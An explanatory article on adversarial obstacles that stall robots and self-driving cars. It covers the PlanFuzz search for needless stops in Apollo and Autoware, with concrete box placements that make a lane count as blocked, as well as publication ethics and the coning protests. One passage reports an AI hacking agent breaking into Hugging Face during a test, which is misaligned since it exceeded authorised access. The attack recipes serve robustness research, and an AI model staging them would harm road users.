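# Adversarial obstacles against robots and self-driving vehicles: misuse, robustness and the ethics of publication

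## How a machine plans its way, and what an adversarial obstacle is

An adversarial obstacle is an object that somebody places near a robot or self-driving vehicle, or falsely adds to its internal map, to disrupt its planner, the software that decides where the machine goes next. Since about 2020 researchers have shown, mostly on open-source driving systems and laboratory robots, that a few well-chosen objects can stop a vehicle that had room to pass, send a robot on a detour or leave a robot arm with no path to its target. This research spans robotics and computer security, and it raises a dispute already familiar in security over whether publishing a weakness helps the people who repair it more than the people who might exploit it. Much of that dispute depends on how a planner responds to objects.

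### A trip without a driver

A driverless taxi first plans its route, choosing streets much as a satnav would. Once the car is moving, sensing, planning and control run in a loop. Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three kinds of sensor its cars use. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds and works through rain and fog. The car also uses a detailed stored map. Software combines all this to work out what is around the car and how it is moving.

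Suppose the taxi now comes to a junction. Behavioural planning chooses between actions such as cruising, stopping and changing lane. Here it must consider the traffic light, other vehicles and pedestrians before deciding whether and when to go. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) places it between route planning and a local planning layer, which turns "go" into an exact line for the car to follow. Local planning is a form of path planning, the computation of a collision-free route from the present position to a goal. In a warehouse robot or a robot arm, path planning may be most of what the planner does. In the taxi, control then converts the line into steering, throttle and brake, the car moves a little, and the sensors report a slightly different scene.

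When Wan and colleagues wrote, engineers programmed the behavioural layer of serious driving systems by hand, as a long set of rules, and learned planners were still experimental. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a different design at Waymo, the leading company. A large learned model takes in the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory, and a separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo, the checks cover physical limits and traffic law. So a faulty rule in the source code of a 2022 open-source system may have no counterpart in a robotaxi of 2026. But the car still has to choose between going and stopping, and excess caution could enter that choice in at least two places, the model that proposes a trajectory and the layer that can reject it.

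### The cost map and the safety buffer

Robots that move around buildings often plan on a cost map, an internal grid of which places are free, occupied or best avoided. The grid is like squared paper laid over the floor plan of a warehouse. Where a beam from the robot's laser scanner hits something, the software marks that square as occupied. It clears the squares the beam crossed, since they must be empty. Squares that no beam has reached stay unknown. ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d* documents this procedure for ROS, a widely used open-source toolkit for robots. The newer navigation package for ROS works on the same principle, and Nav2's *Environmental Representation* describes a grid that the planner searches for a route to the goal.

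A robot has width, so a route that grazes an occupied square would end in a collision. The software therefore spreads cost outwards from every obstacle. Squares closer to it than the robot's own radius are out of bounds for the robot's centre. Beyond that lies the safety buffer, the extra distance a planner keeps from an object, where the cost falls off with distance. For a round robot of radius r, at a distance d from the obstacle, ROS Wiki gives the cost as

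cost(d) = 253 × exp(−k × (d − r))

up to a chosen limit, past which obstacles no longer matter. The default radius there is 0.46 m. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* lists a default limit of 0.55 m and a default k of 10. With those values a square 0.50 m from a box costs about 170, one at 0.54 m costs about 114, and one at 0.60 m costs nothing extra.

If two boxes stand 1 m apart, the robot, which is 0.92 m wide, fits between them with 4 cm to spare on each side. But the middle of the gap is only 0.50 m from either box, so passing through has a high cost. In this design the buffer adds to a route's cost without blocking it, so a planner that minimises total cost will go through the gap if the way round is long and go round if it is short.

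A driving planner may also forbid the car from coming within a fixed distance of any object. It shifts the edge of every object outwards by that distance and checks whether the remaining width is enough for the car. If a passage between two bins is 3 m wide, the car is 2 m wide and the buffer is 0.6 m, only 1.8 m remains. The planner treats the passage as blocked and the car stops, although it would have half a metre of clear road on either side. Wan and colleagues found this type of logic in two open-source driving systems.

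Engineers build in such caution because a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision. ROS stops a robot even when its position data are just older than a set tolerance. Designers also expect this caution to stop a robot needlessly sometimes. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes recovery behaviours for a robot that cannot go on. The robot can clear a cost map that a sensor fault has filled with "fake obstacles", back up, turn on the spot or, if none of this works, message a human operator.

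### What the attacker supplies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on learned systems at the training stage, where an attacker corrupts the data or the model, from attacks at the deployment stage. Adversarial obstacles belong to the deployment stage because they are test-time inputs, a term for anything the finished system receives while operating. The person who places one needs no access to the system's development.

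Otherwise, adversarial obstacles fit the standard categories badly. In that taxonomy, the typical deployment-stage attack is evasion, which alters an input so that a model produces a wrong output. But a planner can identify a cardboard box correctly and still stop. Some of the attacked planners also use no machine learning. A\*, for example, is a classic grid search method that follows fixed rules. Vassilev and colleagues also class evasion as a breach of integrity, meaning wrong outputs, whereas a taxi that is stuck is a loss of availability, meaning that people cannot get the service in time. Robotics researchers adopted the word "adversarial" without adopting the whole taxonomy.

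Three kinds of attack can make a machine misbehave on its way, and they call for different defences.

Someone can put a real object in the scene whose position and size the sensors measure correctly. Any fault is then in how the planner uses those measurements, so sharper cameras would not help.

An attacker can add a false object to a robot's cost map. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to a four-legged robot in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. The floor in front of the robot was unchanged, but the map showed a block there, so the robot walked around it. The attacker needs access to the robot's software or internal messages, so the natural defence is ordinary computer security.

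Somebody can also deceive the sensors. A printed pattern can make a camera system misread a sign, and a signal can feed a sensor false readings (spoofing) or drown out the true ones (jamming). Much research concerns this kind of attack, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats under perception, apart from planning. The term adversarial obstacle covers only the real object and the false map entry.

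How much any such attack matters depends on who could carry it out. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Szvoren and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the robot to arrive late without anyone noticing. This attacker knows the map, the robot's position and its goal, and can alter the cost map, but adds only one obstacle. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, assume an attacker who wants a robot arm to fail at its task. This attacker knows the arm's dimensions and joints, can see the table and the task, and may place a handful of small boxes, but cannot query the planner. Altering the cost map requires a break-in, and anyone who managed that could probably do worse than cause a delay. Placing boxes requires no hacking, only physical access to the workspace and some computation beforehand.

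### Four outcomes

An unnecessary stop is the outcome most specific to cautious planners. Wan and colleagues use the term "semantic denial of service" for the attack that causes it, which makes a planner give up a safe, permitted manoeuvre so that the trip fails or takes far longer. The attack is "semantic" because the program runs to the end but returns a bad decision about the road, whereas in an ordinary software failure it would crash or hang.

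Delay is milder. The robot finds another route and arrives, only later, and an operator may put that down to a busy day.

When a planner finds no path, either none exists or the planner has missed one, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Tang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves no valid path, but they measure how often a planner returns a path within five seconds on a single attempt, so running out of time also counts as a failure. *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) gives a clear example of planners missing a path. Its planners start from a rough trajectory and improve it step by step, following the slope of a cost function. At certain positions, a single obstacle makes that slope ambiguous, so the planner has no clear direction in which to move the trajectory and fails in a simple scene.

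Collision is the most serious outcome of an obstacle attack and the least typical. It requires an object that is missing from the planner's model of its surroundings. Wu and colleagues, whose work Szvoren and colleagues summarise, hid obstacles where a robot's sensors could not detect them, so the robot planned a path straight into them. A stop can still cause a crash indirectly, if a car brakes hard on a motorway exit ramp or blocks the road so that others drive around it in the oncoming lane.

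### Blocking the way and exploiting caution

Exploiting a planner means causing it to fail to proceed when the way is open and a competent driver would continue. A planner that halts for a person or a parked van in its path is working correctly, and Wan and colleagues exclude objects directly ahead from their definition of a flaw. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver pulled his own car in front of Waymo taxis in the autumn of 2026. That did not exploit the planner, because it would have held up a human driver just as well.

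Telling the two apart requires a standard for what a competent driver would do, and free space alone does not provide one. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the right decision is to turn round or go another way even if the lane beside it is physically clear. Wan and colleagues base their standard on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. For instance, a static object wholly off the road should not make a car leave its lane.

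The robot studies also rule out plain obstruction, but their attacks do not quite exploit the planner's caution. Szvoren and colleagues keep their obstacle too small to close off every route. A\* still finds a good path on the map it has, and the weakness is its reliance on that map. Tang and colleagues forbid obstacles right beside the arm's starting position or its goal, since those would make the task trivially impossible. Within that rule, however, they aim to leave no path, and where they fully succeed, no planner could do better. Such a result measures how fragile the task is in that space and should not count as evidence that the planner was too cautious.

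### Chance and choice

Most of these situations can also arise without an attacker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that some taxis froze and caused traffic jams. In places one robotaxi blocked another.

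Safety engineers ask how often a bad situation will arise and how much harm it will do. Security engineers have to assume that someone will create it deliberately, so they can't rely on how often it would arise by chance. Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. A scene that makes the planner fail once in 2 million miles would turn up by chance about twice a week, at scattered places, and an operator might reasonably put it low on the list of repairs. A person who knew the scene and could stage it might produce it twice in an evening outside a fire station. Denver police attribute at least 30 eggings of Waymo cars since September 2026 to one man, which suggests that some people would stage such a scene repeatedly. Wan and colleagues argue for treating needless stops as security flaws for the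 same reason, since an adversary can trigger them more often and choose where they do harm.

Engineers can also use the staged scene. The obstacle that defeats a planner is also a test case for repairing it, or an example for adversarial training, in which developers train a planner on situations generated to make it fail. This makes obstacle research strongly dual-use, meaning that the same finding serves both defence and attack. Tang and colleagues present their method in the same paper as a "necessary stress test" and as a realistic attack that requires no access to the planner. The two descriptions are hard to separate, because engineers learn little about the danger from outsiders if the attacker in the test needs inside access, and each assumption that researchers remove to make the test more realistic also makes the attack easier to carry out.

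## The main views on obstacle attacks and on publishing them

Researchers who publish obstacle attacks usually give two reasons: that the work exposes a danger to machines already in use, and that it helps engineers test planners. Sceptics doubt the danger, because anyone can put an object in a road. Advocates of restraint want someone to weigh the risk of misuse before a paper is published. Some opponents of robotaxis believe people are right to stop the cars. These positions overlap. Wan and colleagues, for example, present their work as both a warning and a testing tool, and a reader could accept the warning but wish they had published less detail.

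### An attacker who picks the moment

Wan and colleagues expect planners in commercial service to lean heavily towards stopping, because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits, ruin a self-driving firm's reputation and halt its business, even when the software was not mainly at fault. In one video they cite, a Waymo car stayed stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. The in-car display showed that the car had perceived the scene correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, though they had no official account of the cause.

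Most stops of this kind are a nuisance. The researchers think they become a security problem once someone can identify the few that would do real damage and stage only those.

In Bell's report for the University of California, Irvine, team member Qi Alfred Chen said that vehicles can't distinguish objects left by accident from those left as part of an attack. Remote staff can't always free the car quickly either. In the video with the cones, the car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to drive out. Waymo has had years to improve its remote operations since then, but requests still piled up during the San Francisco power cut.

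Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might stage such stops to damage a competitor. They also compare the stops to denial-of-service attacks, in which people flood a website with traffic, for political ends or for money, until customers cannot reach it. Jamming a city's traffic could serve either purpose. Szvoren and colleagues, who study smaller robots, focus mainly on financial harm. A thief might delay a delivery robot or divert it past a chosen spot, and someone hostile to an operator might make its robots look unreliable. They add that lives could be at risk if the target were a robot doing disaster relief or rescue work.

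Both teams infer these motives, and some are more convincing than others. A company caught sabotaging a competitor's cars would face the same lawsuits and loss of trust it had hoped to cause. A thief would profit immediately and need to target only one robot, but anyone standing next to a delivery robot can block it without tampering with its map. Szvoren and colleagues name a grave consequence of attacks on rescue robots but don't say who would want it. The political motive has a clear precedent, because people stopped robotaxis in San Francisco for political reasons in 2023 and sought publicity for it.

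### Worst cases as a stress test

Planning researchers tend to care less about who the attacker is. Tang and colleagues argue that a robot arm in a safety-critical job has to plan reliably, because a failure can cause an accident or an expensive stoppage. This is true no matter who put the object there, and imagining an attacker is a good way to find the scenes in which a planner is weakest.

Their argument is stronger because random testing reveals so little. In one simulated table-top scene, they placed a single box 5 cm wide at random, and PRM\*, a widely used planner, still found a path almost every time. When they calculated where to put the box, the planner found a path in 71 per cent of trials. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in tests of driving software. Their search program took 46 seconds on average to expose each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them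 in runs of 24 hours. Such tools look for software crashes and hangs, so they miss a planner that stops the car for no good reason.

The findings may be useful even if no one attacks a robot. Szvoren and colleagues found that the delay from one obstacle depended heavily on the surroundings and was longest where the robot had few other routes. A warehouse manager could use the same calculation to find which aisle must stay clear of stray pallets.

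But worst-case testing can also lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which deals with attacks on image recognition, gives the example of a stop-sign detector that resists tiny malicious alterations but does worse on ordinary signs, which is not obviously an improvement. Engineers face a similar tradeoff with a driving planner. They could get it to drive between two boxes by shrinking its safety buffer, but it would then also pass closer to every parked car. A stress test can identify a scene the planner handles badly, but engineers also need figures for ordinary driving before they change anything.

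### Anyone can block a road

The sceptical case began with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), which tested patterns that make software overlook a stop sign. The researchers printed stop signs altered with three attack methods, photographed them from different distances and checked whether the detector still missed them. Most of the alterations lost their effect, and more did so as the distance grew. A moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so the researchers concluded that makers of self-driving cars might not need to worry. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who did much of the early work on such attacks, interpreted the results differently and told Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector.

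That dispute has little bearing on obstacles, because a cardboard box looks like a box from every angle and the attack works while the car's sensors are working properly. A different sceptical argument, about effort, applies much better. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern. Signs also blow over in the wind, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* notes, so designers have to cope with missing ones anyway. Much the same is true of planners, since anyone who wants to stop a robotaxi can stand in front of it or park across the lane. Companies must prepare for that in any case, and a paper about precisely placed boxes adds little to what even an untrained person already knows.

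The San Francisco protesters, for example, did not need a research paper to find their method. One of them told Disconnect, a technology newsletter, that at a mass bicycle ride they noticed a traffic cone on a driverless car and saw that it had disabled the car.

Defenders of the research can answer that the published attacks offer concealment. A car parked across a lane has a number plate and usually somebody at the wheel, whereas boxes left off the road look like rubbish. Wan and colleagues chose objects that could pass as innocent for this reason, and Szvoren and colleagues used a single obstacle for the same reason. *Adversarial Examples* grants that a less visible attack may go undetected for longer, but says that only some attackers need this. That seems right given the motives above. Protesters want attention and a thief needs only a few minutes, so only a saboteur who plans to return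 week after week gains much from concealment.

The gap between random and calculated placement is also evidence against the idea that any object will do, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a real intruder could ignore the limits that Tang and colleagues set for their attacker and put a crate in front of the robot's arm.

Sceptics can also question whether a laboratory result would hold in a complete vehicle. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles and stress that deceiving one component does not guarantee harm. For instance, attackers who make a lidar register a phantom car struggle to place it within 5 m, where it would directly trigger hard braking. A phantom farther away may still cause hard braking if the software predicts that it will cross the car's path. The rest of the system can therefore weaken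 an attack or strengthen it. An obstacle attack has fewer steps at which it can fail, because the object is real, and Wan and colleagues tested three of the nine flaws they reported with complete driving software in simulation. However, those systems were open-source, and a commercial car may respond differently.

### The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint worry about the papers that do make attacks easier. Their proposals come largely from software security. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) examine AI agents that break into computer systems. Defenders use these agents to find weaknesses, and criminals use them to exploit those weaknesses. Happe, Cito and Wachter don't call for a general ban, and they admit that different ethical traditions give different answers. But they think attackers currently have the advantage in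 resources, so even a small step without scientific novelty becomes alarming if it makes attacks cheaper.

They also distrust researchers' common assurance that a prototype is too weak to be useful to criminals. An agent built on a language model improves whenever its user switches to a better model. The developers of one such prototype reported that newer models improved its results at least sixteenfold.

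Happe and colleagues discuss several remedies. A review board would assess a study's potential for misuse before publication, as in the life sciences, and researchers would test the most dangerous tools only in isolation. Developers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defence. Under structured access, people could use a dangerous capability only through a controlled service, whose operator can log their activity and refuse them access.

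Review before publication is the easiest practice to apply to obstacle attacks, because a board can ask of any attack whether it helps attackers more than defenders. For obstacles the answer will often be reassuring. Like software, a box is cheap and can be used without a laboratory. But a program can attack thousands of computers at once, while somebody has to carry each box to a street, so the harm grows only with the number of people willing to carry them. False entries in a cost map are an exception because they spread as software, and the arguments of software security apply to them almost unchanged.

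Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a repair before publishing. It applies only partly to obstacle attacks, because it requires a specific flaw and a maker who can patch it. Happe and colleagues consider it practically infeasible for general-purpose hacking agents, which have no particular target. Some obstacle attacks raise the same difficulty. One of the nine flaws that Wan and colleagues found was probably a programming error, which a patch could fix. The other eight came from overcautious settings and rules, and nobody can say how long a maker should need to find a better balance. Tang and colleagues exploit the reach and shape of the robot arm itself, which a patch cannot change.

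Controlled access would achieve even less. Wan and colleagues' search program needs the planner's code, so an outsider could not use it against a commercial fleet whose code is secret, and restricting access to the program would mostly inconvenience engineers and students. Tang and colleagues' method does not need the code, which makes it the better candidate for control, but a competent programmer could probably rebuild it from the published description.

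Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Happe and colleagues report that an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of its hacking ability. Safeguards on the model that Hugging Face wanted to use for its investigation blocked the work, so staff used a model they could run themselves. Export controls on intrusion software, introduced by an international agreement in 2013, made it harder for researchers to share vulnerabilities across borders. After protests, the United States declined to implement the original wording, and the controls were narrowed. Keeping obstacle tests from outsiders could likewise shut out small robot makers, who are the least able to write their own tests.

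### Obstruction as protest

Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport, deliberately stopped driverless cars. In July 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission was about to vote on expanding the services of Waymo and its competitor Cruise, which General Motors then owned. Members of the group began putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, and the cars stood still until somebody came to deal with them.

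Their main argument, in the words of the member who spoke to Disconnect, was that "we as a city did not consent to this". The commission is an unelected state body, and the city's transport agency and its fire and police chiefs had all voiced opposition. Manissa Maharawal of American University, who studies protests against the technology industry, similarly said that companies try out products in San Francisco with "very little input from anyone who lives here". The quotation appears in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, which reprints an NPR report. David Zipper, then a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, called active protest "a reasonable response" in a post that the local site Underscore SF reproduced.

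The protesters also argued that the cars were already obstructing the city on their own. According to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had logged 66 incidents since May 2022 and described cars that blocked fire engines and ran over hoses. Police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, and three members of the group, Aditya Bhumbla, Dylan Fabris and Scott Feeney, wrote in California DSA, a socialist publication, that the cars were "effectively above the law". They accepted the name Luddites because the original Luddites sabotaged machines selectively to defend the value of their labour. The group's underlying objection was to cars of every kind. It saw robotaxis as a threat to the city's goals for climate, public transport and road deaths, and recalled that Uber and Lyft had promised less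 congestion and brought more.

The group defended its method as mild. A reporter for Mission Local (2023), a neighbourhood news site, spent a night with four members and recorded that their rules were to try to avoid cars with passengers, stay away from bus stops and the middle of intersections, and leave cones that marked real hazards. "We're not damaging anyone's property," an organiser told the Guardian, and Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* quotes the remark.

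It's unclear how much the cone exploits a planner's caution. Mission Local reports that the cars take a cone as a sign of an emergency, whereas Bhumbla, Fabris and Feeney believe that it blocks the sensors. Waymo said that the protesters misunderstood how its cars operate, but according to an NPR report carried by KQED, neither company answered questions about why a cone disables the cars. A human driver would get out and lift the cone off the bonnet, so the lack of a driver may matter as much as the planner.

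Waymo called the coning vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. Cruise replied that its cars gave free rides to late-night workers and had delivered over two million meals to people short of food, and that obstructing the cars hindered this work and risked causing congestion. Billy Riggs, a transport professor at the University of San Francisco who also advises technology start-ups, defended the cars in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), saying they were electric and safer, with no deaths in millions of miles.

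Riggs's answer addresses whether the cars are good for the city, but not who should decide. A few million miles was also a short record for judging something as rare as a road death. The city's transport agency raised a stronger objection to the protest. It shared the protesters' complaints about stalled robotaxis but refused to endorse any action that might cause more of them to stall. A coned car can hold up a bus or an ambulance just as a confused one can, and the people who coned it can't control what arrives behind it. The group's rules were also hard to follow. It tried to cone a Waymo with a woman inside because the windows were too dark to see her, and on the night that Mission Local describes, it stopped two cars in the middle of a street.

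The argument from consent also works against the protesters, because nobody had elected them either. Taylor cites a report that more than 80,000 people were waiting to try Waymo's service. There is a fair case for coning empty cars in quiet streets as a brief, visible protest before a public vote, and it drew attention to a decision that, by the group's account, most people did not know about. The commission still approved the expansion, by three votes to one. The case is much weaker for stopping cars month after month, or where emergency crews need to pass. It doesn't obviously extend to the man who has been stopping Waymo cars in Denver, whose motives Tangermann describes as hazy.

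### Where the views part

The case for restricting publication depends largely on uplift, meaning what a publication adds to what an attacker could already do. Sceptics put it near zero for obstacles. Advocates of restraint need it to be substantial, because a review that delays harmless papers only slows down defenders. The San Francisco protesters needed no research to obstruct vehicles, but they weren't trying to hide, so their example doesn't show whether research would help a covert attacker.

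People also disagree about how much harm obstruction does. Wan and colleagues consider the worst place an attacker could choose, while Safe Street Rebel picked places where it expected little harm. The researchers' warning could therefore be right even if the protests did little harm. A record of what stopped cars have delayed or damaged would help in judging both the warning and the protests.

If the law deters people, an attack can be easy and still rare. Bhumbla, Fabris and Feeney thought that coning carried no significant risk of arrest, but the protesters would speak to NPR only anonymously because they did not know whether it was legal. Someone who leaves boxes beside a road might be even harder to prosecute, since the boxes need not look like an attack.

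The stress-test argument assumes that engineers can repair the flaws the tests find. Wan and colleagues concede that eight of the nine flaws they report are hard to fix, because making a planner less cautious may also make it less safe. Researchers lose little by warning makers first and then publishing everything if a repair takes only months. But if a flaw will stay open for years, they have to decide whether to publish details that attackers can still use.

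## How roadside objects can stop a self-driving car that has room to pass

Much of the evidence that objects beside a road can stop a self-driving car comes from a testing program called PlanFuzz, which Wan and colleagues presented in 2022. PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a tool that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs until something goes wrong. Its target is semantic denial of service, of which the researchers count two kinds: an emergency or permanent stop, and the abandonment of a manoeuvre that the route requires, such as a turn or a lane change. (The term has since acquired a second meaning: Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, use it for spoken safety warnings that halt a robot run by a language model.)

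### An empty lane that counted as blocked

Version 5.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is a clear example. When the car is following a lane, the planner checks whether the lane is wide enough to drive through. It starts with the lane edges as the limits of the drivable space. For each stationary object on the left, it finds the side nearest the car and adds a 0.4 m safety buffer toward the car. If the edge of that buffer falls inside the lane, it becomes the new left limit. The planner does the same on the right. If the remaining width is less than the car's width, 2.11 m by default, the planner marks the lane as blocked.

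Suppose a lane is 2.7 m wide, which Wan and colleagues give as the minimum for American urban roads, and a cardboard box stands just outside each edge. The planner calculates

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 m

and concludes that a car 2.11 m wide cannot get through. Yet the lane is empty. On a single-lane road the car has no other lane to use, so it stops and stays there.

The car would have just under 30 cm to spare on each side, less than the 40 cm the planner requires. A careful human driver would probably slow down too, but would then drive through. The flaw also depends on a narrow lane. With the same boxes, Apollo would stop in a lane narrower than about 2.9 m, but a 3 m lane would leave 2.2 m of space and Apollo would keep going.

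Autoware, the other open-source system in the study, used a much larger buffer of 1.2 m on each side, so a car as wide as Apollo's would need about 4.5 m between two objects. Ordinary American lanes are at most about 3.6 m wide.

### When is a stop unjustified?

Anyone looking at the two boxes can see that the car should continue, but a testing program needs a rule. The researchers began with a simple one:

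safe to drive → do not stop

A program can't directly check whether it is "safe to drive", because the phrase has no general formula. Wan and colleagues therefore replaced it with conditions that a program can calculate from the positions and movements of nearby objects. They call the result a planning invariant. Each one names a driving scenario, sets limits on the objects around the car, and states what the planner should keep doing while those limits hold. On a single-lane road, for instance, the car should keep going as long as everything nearby stays out of its way.

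The limits follow common driving norms. A stationary object must lie completely outside the lanes that the car plans to use. If w is the width of a lane and l(p) is the sideways distance of a point p from the lane's centre, then

|l(p)| > w/2

must hold for every corner of the object's outline. A pedestrian must stay off the road along the whole of their predicted path and must not be heading towards it. Another vehicle may follow in the same lane, at a safe distance and no faster than the car, or it may keep to a different lane. If every object meets its condition and the planner still gives up, PlanFuzz reports a flaw.

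PlanFuzz's strict rule excludes some harmless scenes, such as a box that protrudes 5 cm into a wide lane, so it will miss some needless stops. The strictness also makes it easier to defend the claim that the stops it does report are needless. The researchers checked each reported flaw by hand and found no false alarms.

But that result depends on accepting their norms. Two of the flaws involve a pedestrian near a crossing at a signalled junction, who stands still off the road in one case and walks away in the other. Many drivers would wait briefly for a person standing at a crossing in case they step out, and the geometric rule doesn't allow for this. Waiting indefinitely is much harder to justify. Boxes and riderless bicycles are clearer examples of flaws, because they won't move into the road by themselves.

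### Searching for scenes that obey the rules

PlanFuzz has to generate scenes that respect all these limits and still make the planner fail. Real roads curve and change width, so randomly placed objects would often break the limits, and the program corrects their positions after placing them. It picks a type, size and position for each object within 80 m of the car, with boxes and similar items between 0.5 m and 2 m in each dimension. If a box lands on the road, the program moves it to the nearest spot completely off the road.

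PlanFuzz then improves its scenes by making small random changes and selecting among the results. If a change would push a box from the right-hand verge into the road, PlanFuzz moves it to the left-hand verge instead. The box keeps its direction of movement and its position along the road, which preserves variety and stops the search from placing every object along the same edge. PlanFuzz sets the speeds and paths of moving objects last.

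The planner receives the true position and size of every object, so faulty cameras or lidar cannot cause a bad decision.

A selective search also needs a way to identify promising scenes. The planner's output is little help, because it stays at "go" for one scene after another and then suddenly changes to "stop". Wan and colleagues found a finer signal in the code's decision branches, where the program compares two values and the result determines what it does next. In the Apollo example, the crucial branch compares the width of the drivable space with the width of the car.

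Suppose one box stands at the left edge of the 2.7 m lane, and the search moves a second box towards the right edge. While the second box is far away, the drivable space is 2.3 m wide, 19 cm more than the car needs. When the box is 30 cm from the right edge, the surplus is 9 cm. At 20 cm, the space shrinks to 2.1 m and the planner declares the lane blocked. The planner's output changes only at this last step, but the surplus starts to fall earlier, so the search can move towards a flaw by keeping the scenes with the smallest surplus.

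A stop usually depends on several branches, so PlanFuzz combines them into one distance. Leaving out a factor for how often the program took each side of a branch, the formula is

D = Σ c × s × (g / G)

where the sum covers every branch that can influence the stop. Here s counts the steps in the code between the branch and the stop decision, g is the smallest gap between the two compared values in the current run, and G is the largest gap in any run so far. The weight c is 1 for branches that control the stop directly and lower for those that only affect the data it uses. If a branch has not run at all, g/G counts as 1. The lane check has two relevant branches, one and two steps away, so D starts at 1 + 2c, with c the lower weight. The first term falls to zero when the planner decides that the lane is blocked.

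PlanFuzz keeps the scenes with the lowest D, recombines and alters them, and repeats. It stops when it finds a flaw or after 100 generations without improvement.

This requires the planner's source code and recorded driving data. Somebody must also write the invariants and mark the lines of code where the planner gives up. The marking took an experienced member of the team less than an hour. These requirements are modest for the engineers who build a planner.

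### Nine flaws in two open-source systems

The researchers tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14. They recorded 40 drives in LGSVL, a driving simulator made by the electronics company LG, five for each of eight scenarios. The scenarios were following a lane on a single-lane or multi-lane road, changing lane, using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, parking, and crossing junctions with traffic lights, with stop signs or with neither. They tested Autoware only on following a lane. Each planning decision in the recordings provided a starting scene for PlanFuzz. There were about 28,800 of these scenes by the paper's detailed count, but 11,912 according to its introduction.

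PlanFuzz found nine flaws.

| System | What the car is doing | What triggers the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lane | A vehicle following behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Something standing in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Objects beside the road | Permanent stop |
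| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

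Eight of the nine can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. In several cases the planner wrongly interprets what other road users are doing. It treats a stationary vehicle with something in front of it as part of a traffic queue, so the car waits for the queue to move. At the stop sign, it treats parked bicycles as traffic that arrived first and has priority.

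All seven Apollo flaws were present in both versions, although Baidu had changed the planner considerably between them. Wan and colleagues also confirmed the flaws in version 6.0, the latest at the time. They found none in parking or at junctions without lights or signs, but a search of this kind can't show that no flaw exists. It may get stuck, or the recordings may not include the kind of road on which a flaw appears. It also returns individual scenes in which the planner fails, not the full range of positions that would cause a stop.

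The team removed parts of PlanFuzz one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The full program took 46 seconds on average to expose a flaw. Without the distance measure to guide it, the search was random and took 208 seconds. Without the step that corrects illegal scenes, it took 165 seconds. The distance measure helped most with the lane-width flaw in Apollo, where it cut the search time from about 21 minutes to under three.

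These times understate how hard the flaws were to find, because every run began from one of seven scenes in which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw. But they do suggest that the flaws were not deeply hidden, since even random placement found all nine within a day when given the code, a suitable starting scene and a rule for recognising a needless stop.

### From a decision to a stationary car

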